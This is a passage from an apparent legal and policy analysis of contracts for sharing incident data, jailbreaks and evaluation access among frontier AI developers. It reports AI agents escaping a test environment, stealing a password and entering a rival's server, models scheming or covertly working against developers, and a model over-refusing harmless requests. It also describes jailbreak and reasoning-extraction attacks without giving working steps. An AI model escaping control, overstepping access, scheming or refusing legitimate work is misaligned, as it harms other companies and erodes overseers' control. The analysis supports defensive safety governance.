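1. Detecting threats and profiling attackers.
2. Developing models more safely, including by generating artificial training data to close known safety gaps.
3. Strengthening incident response plans in advance.
4. Designing safety and security evaluations.
5. Improving safeguards against known attacks.
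6. Advancing safety research.
7. Writing internal safety policies and compliance procedures.
8. Monitoring systems for misuse or unauthorised access.
9. Finding and fixing weaknesses in the recipient's own systems.

The list gives safety teams broad permissions, but two entries are open to dispute. The incident response entry covers plans made "in advance" and does not mention an attack in progress, although a member responding to one could probably rely on the entries for threat detection and monitoring. The entry on model development lets a member train on material derived from a rival's report. If company A sends company B a collection of hacking jailbreaks, B can use it to train its model to refuse them. The same training might also make B's model better at hacking, and the published summary doesn't explain what happens in that case.

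*Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) calls the agreement a "voluntary information sharing side agreement", and the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 says it "enables signatories to share". "Voluntary" most naturally describes the decision to share information. On that reading, a member can withhold a jailbreak for six months without breaking a promise, but it probably breaks one if it uses a jailbreak it received to build a competing product.

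The Frontier Model Forum does not appear to have published the agreement. In September 2026, its *Publications* page listed the announcement and the progress update but not the text. Outsiders therefore can't tell which law governs the agreement, how long recipients must keep information secret, or whether they may pass it to a contractor or a government. They also can't tell what a member owes for misusing a report or whether it must delete its copies when it leaves. The summaries might even omit a duty to warn in an emergency, though that is unlikely given the word "voluntary". A company thinking of joining should ask for the full text before it counts on receiving anything.

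According to the progress update, members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and safety protocols, and the Forum has used the arrangement to develop guidance and test datasets for requests that could serve either harmless or dangerous purposes. In May the Forum added that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It did not give the number of reports or name any flaw that one member fixed because another had warned it. The Forum has good reason not to publish working jailbreaks, but it could, without helping an attacker, publish how many reports members sent and how long they waited before sending them.

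The Forum's agreement restricts sharing to members, which don't include Hugging Face or xAI. It therefore gave Hugging Face no claim to OpenAI's logs in July. The Forum said in February that it planned to test sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

### What members shared about distillation

More is known about adversarial distillation, because the companies have discussed it in public. It means training on a model's outputs without its developer's permission. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) distinguishes it from authorised distillation, which developers routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models.

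In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information through the Forum to detect such copying, mainly by Chinese companies. According to the version in Hindustan Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. Unnamed sources said the exchange remained limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust law allowed.

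*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, reports that the companies copying U.S. models deliberately spread their requests across several providers so that no single provider sees the whole campaign. One company's records therefore aren't enough. A few hundred unusual accounts at Anthropic may look like ordinary misuse until OpenAI reports the same pattern from the same network.

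A few months after Bloomberg's April report, Just Security wrote that American companies "are not collaborating with each other to stop this adversarial extraction". Meserole's remarks in the same article largely reconcile the two accounts. Members had cautiously discussed how to identify distillation, but not how to counter it. So the April exchange was apparently about recognising a campaign, and Just Security's claim holds for joint action against one, such as agreeing to limit who can use new models. The claim is too broad as a general statement that the companies don't collaborate on distillation. Bloomberg did report that the companies also hoped to prevent copying, but each can block suspicious accounts on its own after sharing information with the others.

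OpenAI also later gave the Forum its findings about an attack on its models, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. In July 2026 more than 4,000 users sent the models 16,000 requests designed to extract their hidden reasoning, the working that a model doesn't show in its answer. In September Anthropic described a similar attack on its own models. Independent researchers had also recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models by having a weaker model from the same company write out the encrypted text in plain language.

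OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are rivals, but they should warn one another because they have related weaknesses. OpenAI had shut the campaign down by July 28 and published its account on September 30, but the press coverage doesn't include the date of its report to the Forum. Anthropic and Google may have received the findings within days or after two months, whereas a binding contract would have set the date.

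OpenAI later published some of its lessons in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. In its internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra's updated safeguards. Publishing helps developers outside the Forum, but attackers can read the lessons too, so a company will usually share the most useful details only through a private channel.

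Distillation also complicates limits on how recipients may use shared data, because blocking it protects a company's revenue whatever the company's motive. The Forum lets members use threat information "solely for safety and security purposes", but American officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs the country's developers billions of dollars a year in profit. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) recommended to senators that efforts against distillation focus on measures, such as sharing threat intelligence, that also help against other threats. A contract could avoid much of the dispute over permitted use by naming distillation as a covered threat and letting recipients use the data to match and block accounts but not for pricing or sales.

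### Whether statutory reports reach a rival

The agreement lets members keep an incident to themselves. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act require incident reports, but these go to governments. All three laws apply to the largest models, identified partly by the amount of computation used in training. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives the threshold as 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in the two states.

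| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline | Who receives the report | What a rival gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; an authority such as the police in an imminent danger | Anonymised annual summaries from 2027 |
| RAISE Act (New York), from January 1, 2027 | Much the same incidents as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | That office's annual report |
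| AI Act (EU) | A serious incident involving a model with "systemic risk" | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No report of its own |

California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, which the statute defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer might therefore never have to report an intrusion like July's, which injured nobody.

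The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines for reporting incidents "without undue delay". Developers that sign it have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the authorities to protect the trade secrets and confidential information in these reports.

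None of the three laws gives developers a right to see their rivals' incident reports. An authority that spots a flaw common to several models might choose to warn their developers, but companies can't rely on it. Once the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems apply, a business that uses such a system and discovers a serious incident must immediately tell the system's provider. A developer that used a competitor's system to screen job applicants would therefore have to warn that competitor about a serious incident, but this duty wouldn't extend to other developers whose systems had the same flaw.

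The Frontier Model Forum argues that near misses and early warnings should be reported through voluntary channels, because a broad legal duty would make serious reports harder to find. This is a reasonable concern for an authority with limited staff, but for a rival developer, a near miss may be the most valuable kind of report because there is still time to fix the same weakness. Two developers can agree by contract to share near misses without new legislation.

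### The clauses a binding contract needs

Suppose companies A and B have signed a contract to send each other certain incident data. On a Friday night, A is testing how well an unreleased model can hack. Agents running the model break out of the test environment, copy 400 conversations between A's support staff and its customers, and use a stolen password to enter one of B's servers. At 9 a.m. on Saturday, A's security staff find B's password among the agents' files.

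#### Trigger

The contract has to say that A "must", rather than "may", send the data, and it has to define what triggers this duty. "A serious safety incident" is a poor trigger because A and B could argue for days about what counts as serious. A better trigger is that A's security staff have reasonable grounds to believe that A's model has entered B's systems. They can judge that on Saturday morning, before they know how the agents escaped.

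If the deadline for sharing starts only when a company learns of an incident, the company benefits from not looking for one. In July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the credentials, so a 24-hour deadline running from that discovery would have changed nothing. Hugging Face needed OpenAI to search sooner. The contract should therefore also let B send A a suspicious server name or account and require A to check its own records and answer within a day.

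Jailbreaks need a different trigger, because some work on many models but do little harm. The Forum has proposed a rating system that could eventually supply one. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from zero to three, for how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. The Forum is taking comments until December 21, 2026, and advises against relying on the system before then.

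If A and B later adopt the scoring system, they should agree on which version to use. They should also agree on a date for the comparison, because the system scores a jailbreak against what attackers can already do with other tools, and the same jailbreak may score lower in 2028 than in 2026. The system rates only help with cyberattacks, so a jailbreak that produced instructions for growing a pathogen would need a separate trigger in the contract.

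#### Deadline and minimum contents

The Forum warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if they assume that someone has already found the cause. A and B can avoid this by dividing the delivery into stages, all counted from Saturday at 9 a.m.:

| Deadline | What A sends | What A holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | The name of the compromised account, the server's address, and whether the agents are still running | The password itself |
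| 24 hours | A timeline, the network addresses and accounts the agents used, and the names of B's files they opened | Unconfirmed theories about the cause |
| 72 hours | The commands, the agents' messages to one another, the attack code, the model and its safeguard settings | The 400 conversations and A's release plans |
| 30 days | The cause and A's fix | Legal advice |

The July attack shows why the third delivery has to include more than commands. Holland & Knight reports that about 1,200 agents were involved and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. A recipient with only the commands would miss how the agents coordinated. Without the models' names and settings, it couldn't judge whether its own models might do the same.

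A developer sharing incident data will not want to guarantee that early information is correct, and the recipient shouldn't insist on a guarantee, because it would make the developer slower to share. The recipient should instead ask the developer to correct errors promptly and keep the original logs.

A's lawyers may want to wait to notify B until they have decided whether A must also report the incident to the state. The contract should forbid that delay. It can add that a notice to B isn't an admission that the law requires a report, but this won't bind a regulator, and the notice will show what A knew on Saturday. The Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to reporting duties. A can reduce that risk by having one person track the deadlines for notifying B and for reporting to the state from the first hour.

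#### Covered uses and onward disclosure

The Forum's nine uses are a good starting point, but the contract should also let B use the logs to contain an attack in progress. B may then use them to expel the agents, repair its server and test its own models for the same behaviour. B may not use them to make its models more capable, to work out what A plans to release or to approach A's customers. Since B's engineers can't forget what they read, the contract should keep the logs away from staff who train or sell B's models. It should also require B to protect any trade secrets in the logs.

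Security teams already use a set of labels called the Traffic Light Protocol to show how far information may be shared. RED restricts it to the individuals who receive it, and AMBER+STRICT to their organisation. AMBER also allows sharing with the organisation's clients when they need to know, GREEN with a wider community, and CLEAR with everyone. The American agencies marked their distillation advisory CLEAR. The labels are not legally binding on their own, so the contract has to require B to follow them.

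If A marks its logs AMBER+STRICT, B can't show them to outside investigators it hires. The contract should let B share the logs with investigators, lawyers and insurers who accept the same limits. It must also allow disclosures that the law requires. For example, if B is listed in the United States, it must tell investors about a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that the attack is material. B can promise to warn A first where the law permits and to disclose no more than it has to.

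#### Personal and customer data

B doesn't need the 400 conversations to secure its server, so A should remove them before it sends the logs. If a relevant entry contains a customer's name, A can replace the name with a code and keep the key. But the agents may have left a copy of the conversations on B's server, so the contract should require B to isolate any such copy, read only as much of it as the investigation needs, and delete it once A has confirmed what it contains.

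In the United States, the Stored Communications Act limits when companies that offer communication services to the public may reveal the contents of messages. They may generally give other records, such as account details and network addresses, to another private company. Courts haven't settled how the Act applies to conversations with chatbots, so A should be more careful with prompts than with addresses. Just Security lists the data that think-tank researchers consider useful against distillation, and most of it is the kind that is easier to share, such as account indicators, network origins and patterns of behaviour. The list also includes hashed prompts, which are coded fingerprints that let two companies find matching prompts without exchanging the text.

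European and British data-protection law also applies to the addresses if they can identify a person. It recognises network security as a legitimate reason to use personal data, but A may send only what B needs. If A decides how the support conversations are used, it normally has 72 hours to tell the data-protection authority about the breach. If it only holds them for business clients, it must tell those clients without undue delay. Sending personal data from Europe to an American company may require approved contract terms, which A and B should sign in advance.

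A's confidentiality promises to its customers may be a bigger obstacle to sharing incident data than any statute. Before it signs with B, A should change its standard customer terms to allow limited sharing for security.

#### Legal privilege

Privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers, and often material prepared for a lawsuit, from an opponent in court. It doesn't protect the underlying facts. A would therefore usually have to produce its logs if B sued, whether or not it had already shared them. The risk for A is that if it sends B an analysis written for A's own lawyers, it could lose the right to withhold that analysis from any opponent.

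Hiring investigators through a law firm does not always protect their report from disclosure in a lawsuit, though companies sometimes assume it does. Capital One hired the security firm Mandiant this way after its 2019 data breach, but a federal court in Virginia ordered it to give the report to customers who were suing. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for such work and would have needed a similar report even without the lawsuit. It had also given the report to about 50 employees and four regulators.

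American courts sometimes let companies with a common legal interest exchange privileged documents without losing the privilege. A can't count on that here, because B may seek compensation from A for the break-in. A clause saying that sharing waives no privilege binds B but not A's customers. English courts are more willing to accept that a document shown in confidence for a limited purpose stays privileged against outsiders. Under either system, A should run one investigation to produce facts for B and another to help A's lawyers advise it, and send B only the findings of the first.

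A may also ask B to promise not to use the logs in a lawsuit. B has little reason to agree, since it would give up evidence against the company whose agents attacked it. Under a fairer clause, sharing the logs would not count as an admission of fault or a waiver of any claim.

#### Deletion

A will want B to return or destroy the logs once B has repaired the damage, perhaps after 90 days. The contract also has to settle what happens to anything B made from them. B should keep its detection rules and fixes, because removing them would reopen the vulnerability. If B trained a safeguard on the logs, it can't simply remove their influence, so A should decide before sending them whether to allow that training. B may need a longer deadline for deleting the logs from its backups.

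B must also keep the logs if it expects a lawsuit or an investigation, because a court can penalize it for destroying evidence. The deletion clause should suspend the deadline in that case and limit access to the people handling the dispute. The 400 conversations need separate treatment, because A's customers have an interest in their removal and B may need to prove only that its server held them. B could keep a record of the file names, dates and fingerprints and ask A to preserve the originals. Before deleting its copy, B should get A's written agreement and, if necessary, the court's approval.

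## Contracts for evaluation access

A developer that wants to test a rival's released model can open an account like any other customer. Its contract with the rival is then on the rival's standard terms, which forbid much of what a safety tester does and let the rival end access at short notice.

### What a rival gets as an ordinary customer

OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025 forbids customers, with limited exceptions, to "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". It also forbids them to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". A jailbreak test is an attempt to bypass these safeguards, so a tester would breach the agreement even if it reported every jailbreak to OpenAI. A newer version took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, so these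 clauses may have changed and are worth checking against the live page.

Anthropic's terms, as ConductAtlas quotes them, forbid a customer to "access the Services to build a competing product or service". They also forbid training competing models and reselling the service "except as expressly approved by Anthropic". Anthropic uses the same words in its terms for schools. The exception lets Anthropic approve a rival's safety test in writing. But it could be read to cover only resale, so the approval should also confirm that the test doesn't breach the clause.

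The two companies differ more on how they can end a customer's access. Anthropic can terminate for any reason with 30 days' notice, according to the clause that ConductAtlas reproduces. It can also suspend the service, for instance if a supplier cuts off something Anthropic needs, and ConductAtlas quotes a sentence in which Anthropic accepts no liability for the customer's losses. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI needs a reason to terminate, such as a serious breach that the customer fails to fix within 30 days. But it can suspend access over any breach, including a tester's attempt at a jailbreak, without notice if necessary. ConductAtlas's summary of the 2026 version lists much the same grounds.

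A tester that thinks OpenAI suspended it wrongly would gain little from a claim. The agreement requires the two sides to spend up to 60 days trying to settle before they go to arbitration, and a short test would be over by then. It also normally caps OpenAI's liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, which could be zero if the tester was using free credits.

The agreement also bars each side from making "any public statement about its relationship with the other Party" without written permission. Without that permission, the tester could perhaps publish its results, but it would have trouble explaining how it got them.

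A signed side letter may not solve these problems, because OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on November 13, override a customer's agreement with OpenAI wherever the two conflict. They apply to the standard agreement and to any "other agreement you have with us governing your use of the Services", which could include a contract for safety testing. Such a contract therefore needs a clause that gives it priority over the terms, including later versions.

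### What OpenAI and Anthropic tested in 2025

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI relaxed some of their restrictions for each other. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, and they published separate reports on August 27. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

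Both testers used the public API. Each host relaxed some safeguards outside its models, such as safety filters, that would have interrupted the tests. The models kept the refusals they had learned in training.

Anthropic did most of its testing with an automated auditor. A version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusals played the user, invented situations from about 250 starting instructions and held long conversations with each model. Another copy of Claude then scored the transcripts. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users who asked for spyware or advice on planning a terrorist attack, and in most cases a direct request was enough. In a separate automated test, GPT-4.1 gave details of how to weaponise anthrax. The reasoning model o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models on most tests, though it wrongly refused harmless requests in about 4% of the extreme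 scenarios, compared with under 1% for Sonnet 4. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily.

OpenAI tested whether two Claude models put a developer's instructions above a user's, resist jailbreaks, avoid inventing facts, and refrain from scheming, or covertly pursuing their own aims. In one test of instruction priority, both kept a password secret in every trial. They resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On hard factual questions, they declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often but invented more facts. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed the least.

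Neither company treats its results as a ranking, partly because of the limited access they had. Anthropic ran OpenAI's models in a text-only set-up built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use mistakes in about 6% of transcripts. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, a stronger model, because its test software didn't work with the API that o3-pro required. Nor could Anthropic run any test that depends on reading a model's private reasoning.

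The companies exchanged results before publication so that each could catch misunderstandings about its models. Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluator Apollo Research helped arrange the exercise. Neither company appears to have published a contract, so outsiders can't tell whether a company could have vetoed a finding about its own models or stopped the tests partway through.

OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run and wanted more standard tools for next time. But Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take so much organising. They thought publishing tests for anyone to use might work better at scale.

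Fortune (2026) wrote in March that the two companies had "collaborated at times" on testing each other's models before release. That conflicts with both companies' reports, which describe tests of models that were already public. The article doesn't mention a second exercise, and any that took place has had less publicity than the first.

### The access that Anthropic withdrew

On August 1, 2025, after the tests but before the reports came out, Anthropic announced that it had revoked OpenAI's access to Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI engineers had been using Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, ahead of GPT-5's launch. Anthropic called this "a direct violation of our terms of service". OpenAI replied that it had used its access for benchmarking and safety improvements, as the rest of the industry does.

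The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, citing WIRED, reports that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared the model with its own on coding, creative writing, and sensitive subjects such as self-harm and child sexual abuse. A safety team would also run the sensitive comparisons, but OpenAI could have used the same results to tune GPT-5 before its launch, and Anthropic couldn't have distinguished the two purposes from the prompts.

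Anthropic said it would continue to allow access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations", but didn't clarify whether OpenAI would qualify. Like the larger pledges, the statement is a public promise without a named beneficiary, so it would face the same difficulties in court.

The withdrawal apparently didn't disrupt the joint exercise. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI and Anthropic team up for joint AI safety study*, reports that it affected a separate OpenAI team and that OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba called the two events unrelated. Nicholas Carlini, one of the Anthropic researchers in the exercise, said he wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access to Claude. This is good evidence of goodwill between the research teams, but it guaranteed OpenAI's researchers no access if Anthropic's management or lawyers disagreed. If the tests had run a month later, they might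 have stopped along with the rest of OpenAI's access.

That June, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the coding tool Windsurf, Anthropic had already withdrawn most of Windsurf's access to Claude. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan cited limited computing power but also said, "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." OpenAI never completed the purchase. An evaluator could likewise lose access because a rival is rumoured to be buying it, even if the sale never happens.

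### What evaluators and governments get

Companies that don't build competing models get much deeper access. ITPro describes what OpenAI's four outside evaluators will do under the agreements it announced in November 2026:

- Apollo Research will study whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. It will see training data, behaviour that OpenAI's systems have flagged and records of how OpenAI intervened.
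- METR will carry out separate assessments of alignment and of monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI itself runs after the main phase of training.
- Goodfire's researchers will work at OpenAI and analyse models while they are still in training.

The evaluators can also question the staff who built the systems. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI could only prompt each other's models and read the answers. An evaluator that can inspect the monitoring system might find a dangerous action that the system missed, which prompting from outside would not reveal.

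Anthropic has also opened some of its safety work to METR, which in October 2025 published a review of Anthropic's first report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. METR was checking Anthropic's evidence and reasoning, so it needed a different kind of access than it would need to test the model. Anthropic's later promise to embed outside evaluators goes further, since a reviewer who is present during training can ask for evidence that the company didn't think to put in a report.

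Governments have had deep access for longer. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* describes the work of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute in 2025. OpenAI gave the UK institute versions of its models without guardrails, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and internal guidance on its safety policies. Anthropic gave both governments' researchers access to its models and to the classifier (an automated filter) it uses to catch jailbreaks.

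This access seems to be worth having. The American researchers found two flaws in OpenAI's agent that OpenAI's engineers had at first thought useless to an attacker. By combining them with a known way of hijacking agents, the researchers took over another user's agent in half their attempts. Anthropic learned of a jailbreak so serious that, instead of patching it, the company rebuilt its whole system of safeguards. Anthropic concluded that deeper access can lead to more sophisticated discoveries.

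A developer has reasons to give these testers more access than it would give a rival. METR has no chatbot of its own to improve with what it learns, and a government institute that leaked a company's secrets would soon lose other companies' cooperation. But rivals have useful experience building similar systems and finding their weaknesses. OpenAI said that Anthropic's tests had covered unusual behaviour that its own tests didn't prioritise.

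A neutral evaluator could combine some of these advantages. A rival would give its tests to an evaluator such as METR, which would run them on the host's model and report only the failures. The rival would have no access to the model, and the host could not train its model to pass the tests because it would never see them. The rival would lose the chance to follow up on a strange answer, so this works better for a fixed set of questions than for an open-ended search.

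The public record is much fuller on what testers receive than on their rights in a dispute:

| Arrangement | Access | Public terms on publication | Public terms on ending access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | Released models with their usual filters | OpenAI: no statement about the relationship without written permission | Anthropic: 30 days' notice for any reason. OpenAI: uncured breach or insolvency. Both can suspend sooner |
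| OpenAI–Anthropic exercise, 2025 | Released models with some filters relaxed | The companies exchanged results, then each published its own report | None known |
| OpenAI's four evaluators, 2026 | Some unreleased models, training data, source code, monitoring systems, staff | Reports to come; who approves them is unknown | None known |
| Government institutes, 2024–2025 | Unreleased models, versions without guardrails, safeguard prototypes | Companies and institutes have published summaries | None known; some tests had a fixed period |

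The gap on publication matters because deep access can come with a veto over what the evaluator publishes. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text. OpenAI may have had good reason, since METR had received confidential information, but readers can't know what an evaluator would have written without such a review. The four new agreements may or may not contain a similar condition.

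### What the host should have to provide

If a developer agrees to let a rival test one of its models, the rival could promise the same access in return or promise to share its findings. Either promise would normally supply the consideration that a contract needs. The contract should define the access precisely enough that the developer can't comply with it and still make the test useless.

#### Model version

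If a contract promises access to "your most capable model", that phrase can refer to a different model by the time the tester has set up its software. Before the 2025 reports came out, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 4.1, so the reports covered models that the companies were already replacing. The contract should name a particular saved version and require the host to keep it unchanged until the tests end. Otherwise, an update during testing could mix results from two models under one name. The tester should also have the right to repeat its main tests on the successor.

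If the saved version is unreleased, both sides' lawyers will need to look at competition law before any results change hands.

#### Safeguard settings

According to the 2025 reports, the hosts relaxed "some" external safeguards, but the reports don't specify which filters were still running. A schedule to the contract should list each filter and whether it is on, off or relaxed. The settings can change the result completely, as they did in Anthropic's hacking tests of Claude Opus 5.5.

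The tester should be able to run the model both with its filters off, to learn what the model would do if someone got past them, and with them on, to learn what the public can get the product to do. GPT-4.1's advice on anthrax came from a run with the filters off, but a newspaper could easily have reported it as something ChatGPT tells its users.

The schedule should also cover how testers will technically access the models. Anthropic might have avoided its trouble with tools and with o3-pro if someone at OpenAI had been responsible for helping Anthropic's testers connect. A tester that needs to read a model's private reasoning should ask for that explicitly. The host will be reluctant because of the risk of distillation, but it could let the tester's staff read the text on a secure computer without taking a copy.

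#### Volume

Safety tests need a surprising number of answers. Anthropic's main scores rested on about 1,000 conversations in which the model spoke 16 times, and 250 longer ones in which it presumably spoke 40 times. If each model went through the full set, that comes to

1,000 × 16 + 250 × 40 = 26,000 answers per model.

The campaign to extract hidden reasoning, which OpenAI detected in July 2026, involved only 16,000 requests. An honest evaluation can involve more, so a system that looks for suspicious traffic may flag the evaluation more readily than a theft. The host should register the tester's accounts in advance, agree daily and total limits with the tester, and exempt the accounts from automatic blocking below those limits. The limits also protect the host, since a tester that suddenly wants ten times as many answers should have to explain why.

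#### Duration

A short test can leave open the most important question, which is how much the model can do. The Center for AI Policy's *OpenAI's Latest Threats Make a Mockery of Its Claims to Openness* quotes a statement that, in the period METR had access to OpenAI's o1-preview, released in 2024, it "could not confidently upper-bound" the model's ability to act autonomously. METR could show some of what the model could do but couldn't rule out that it could do more. The advocacy group blames OpenAI for releasing the model anyway. A tester should at least be able to ask for more time, though more time might not have produced an answer in this case.

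The contract should set a number of working weeks for testing, starting when the tester's software first runs successfully, and add back any days on which access fails. It should also require the test to end before the host's launch. The American and British institutes had only a limited period to test the finished o1 in 2024, but NIST, the American institute's parent agency, reports that OpenAI received their findings before release. A rival could also ask to deliver its findings before release without asking for a say over the launch date. Giving a rival that say would create a competition problem of its own.

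### What the tester may do with the results

#### The ban on training

The host will rightly insist that the tester not train its models on the answers, but it can be hard to say what counts as training. Anthropic used Claude to score OpenAI's transcripts, which involved no training. If it had taught a new scoring model to imitate those scores, it would have trained a model on text that partly came from OpenAI. A tester that sees a rival's model refuse a dangerous request gracefully may also want its own model to do the same.

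A better clause lists the permitted uses, which are measuring the host's model, improving the tester's own tests and fixing a flaw that both companies' models share. It bars the tester from using the model's answers as training data, to choose between versions of a product or to plan a launch. OpenAI and Anthropic quarrelled in August 2025 partly because the standard terms don't distinguish between testing a rival's model for safety and testing it to compete with it.

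The tester should also keep its evaluations separate from its other uses of the host's models. If only a named safety team uses the registered accounts, the host can check the logs for coding questions, which would suggest that product engineers had used the accounts. The tester could also show that its safety team had followed the rules even if another team hadn't.

The contract should also restrict the host, which can see every prompt that reaches its servers. If the host trains its next model on the tests, the model may pass them without being any safer. In its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI promises not to use customers' prompts to improve its services without their consent, but it can use "feedback" freely, and a report of test results might count as feedback. The contract should exclude test questions from feedback while leaving the host free to fix the problems they expose.

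#### Publication

Software companies have long tried to control what testers publish. After the computer scientist David DeWitt published unflattering measurements of Oracle's database in the 1980s, Oracle added a licence term barring users from publishing such results without its permission. Other database companies copied the term, which lawyers still call a DeWitt clause. An AI developer would be even more tempted to use such a clause against a rival, whose report it could dismiss as advertising.

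The tester should have a right to publish after giving the host a fixed period, perhaps 21 days, to correct errors and identify dangerous details. OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar when they exchanged results in 2025. Under the contract, the host could attach a reply but could not block a conclusion or make publication depend on its approval. In return, the tester should disclose the model version, the settings and any problems with its equipment, as Anthropic did when it admitted that its software had put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. The tester should also promise not to use the findings in advertisements.

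The tester's right to publish has to override the host's standard rule on publicity, and it should remain in force after the contract ends. Otherwise, a host that disliked the early results could end access and then argue that the tester no longer had permission to discuss them.

#### Dangerous findings

Some results are too dangerous to hold until the final report or to include in it. Anthropic reported that GPT-4.1 had explained how to weaponise anthrax, but removed the name of the agent and the steps from the transcript. The contract should require the tester to send such a result to a named security contact at the host within a day, through a secure channel, and to limit who can open the tester's own copy.

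The host should have to answer a report within a set time, because a developer can misjudge a flaw in its own system. OpenAI's engineers thought the two flaws in its agent were harmless until the American researchers combined them with another technique. If the host dismisses a report, the tester should be able to keep investigating without breaching the contract. After a period such as 90 days, a common limit for software flaws, the tester could publish a description that doesn't help an attacker, even if the host hasn't finished the repair.

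A jailbreak found in the host's model often works on the tester's model too, and may work on a third developer's. The tester therefore needs permission to repair its own model at once and to warn the third developer or a government institute in confidence. Without that permission, a strict secrecy clause would legally bar the tester from disclosing a danger it knew about.

A contract cannot make a criminal test legal. OpenAI's comparison of Claude with its own models reportedly covered child sexual abuse material. A tester can usually check whether a model refuses written requests on the subject, but American law has no general exemption for safety researchers who cause a model to produce illegal images. The two sides should exclude such tests or get specialist advice first.

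### When the host may end the access

A rival developer can't build a serious test programme on access that the host may end for any reason with 30 days' notice. But the host does need to be able to cut off access immediately in an emergency. If the tester's agents broke out of their test environment, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, the host shouldn't have to wait for an arbitrator.

The contract can allow immediate suspension for a short list of reasons, such as a stolen key, a legal prohibition, or clear evidence that the tester is training on the answers. The host should suspend only the account involved, explain the reason in writing within a day, and restore access once the tester has fixed the problem. If the host ends access without a listed reason, it should owe the tester an equal period of access later or a fixed sum, because the standard liability cap, tied to what the tester has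 paid, would make wrongful termination cost the host almost nothing.

A breach elsewhere in the tester's company shouldn't count as a breach by its safety team. In August 2025, Anthropic could have left a safety team's access alone while objecting to OpenAI's engineers using Claude Code. A clause could have required this, as long as the safety team had kept its accounts and results separate. Anthropic would be more likely to accept such a clause if it could inspect the logs to confirm the separation.

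Windsurf's experience suggests another limit on the host's right to end access. If the tester is an independent company, the host can reasonably end access when one of the host's rivals buys the tester, but not when the press merely reports that the two are in talks. The tester can promise to tell the host when it signs a deal, and the contract can require a pause in access to the most sensitive material until the deal closes or falls through.

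A tester that loses its access should not try to get around the block, even if it believes the host has broken the contract. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop. The tester should keep its records and use any procedure the contract provides for restoring access. The host should have to preserve the saved version of the model and the tester's logs until the dispute is resolved, because regaining access is useless if the model no longer exists.

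## Contracts for transferring model weights

A company that holds a copy of a rival's model can keep using it after the rival withdraws permission. This makes weights the most dependable resource in an emergency, but it is also the main reason an owner would refuse to share them. There is no publicly known transfer of closed frontier weights between rivals for safety purposes. One may have happened confidentially, but without a public example, anyone drafting such a contract today has to borrow from commercial deals and the general law of secrets.

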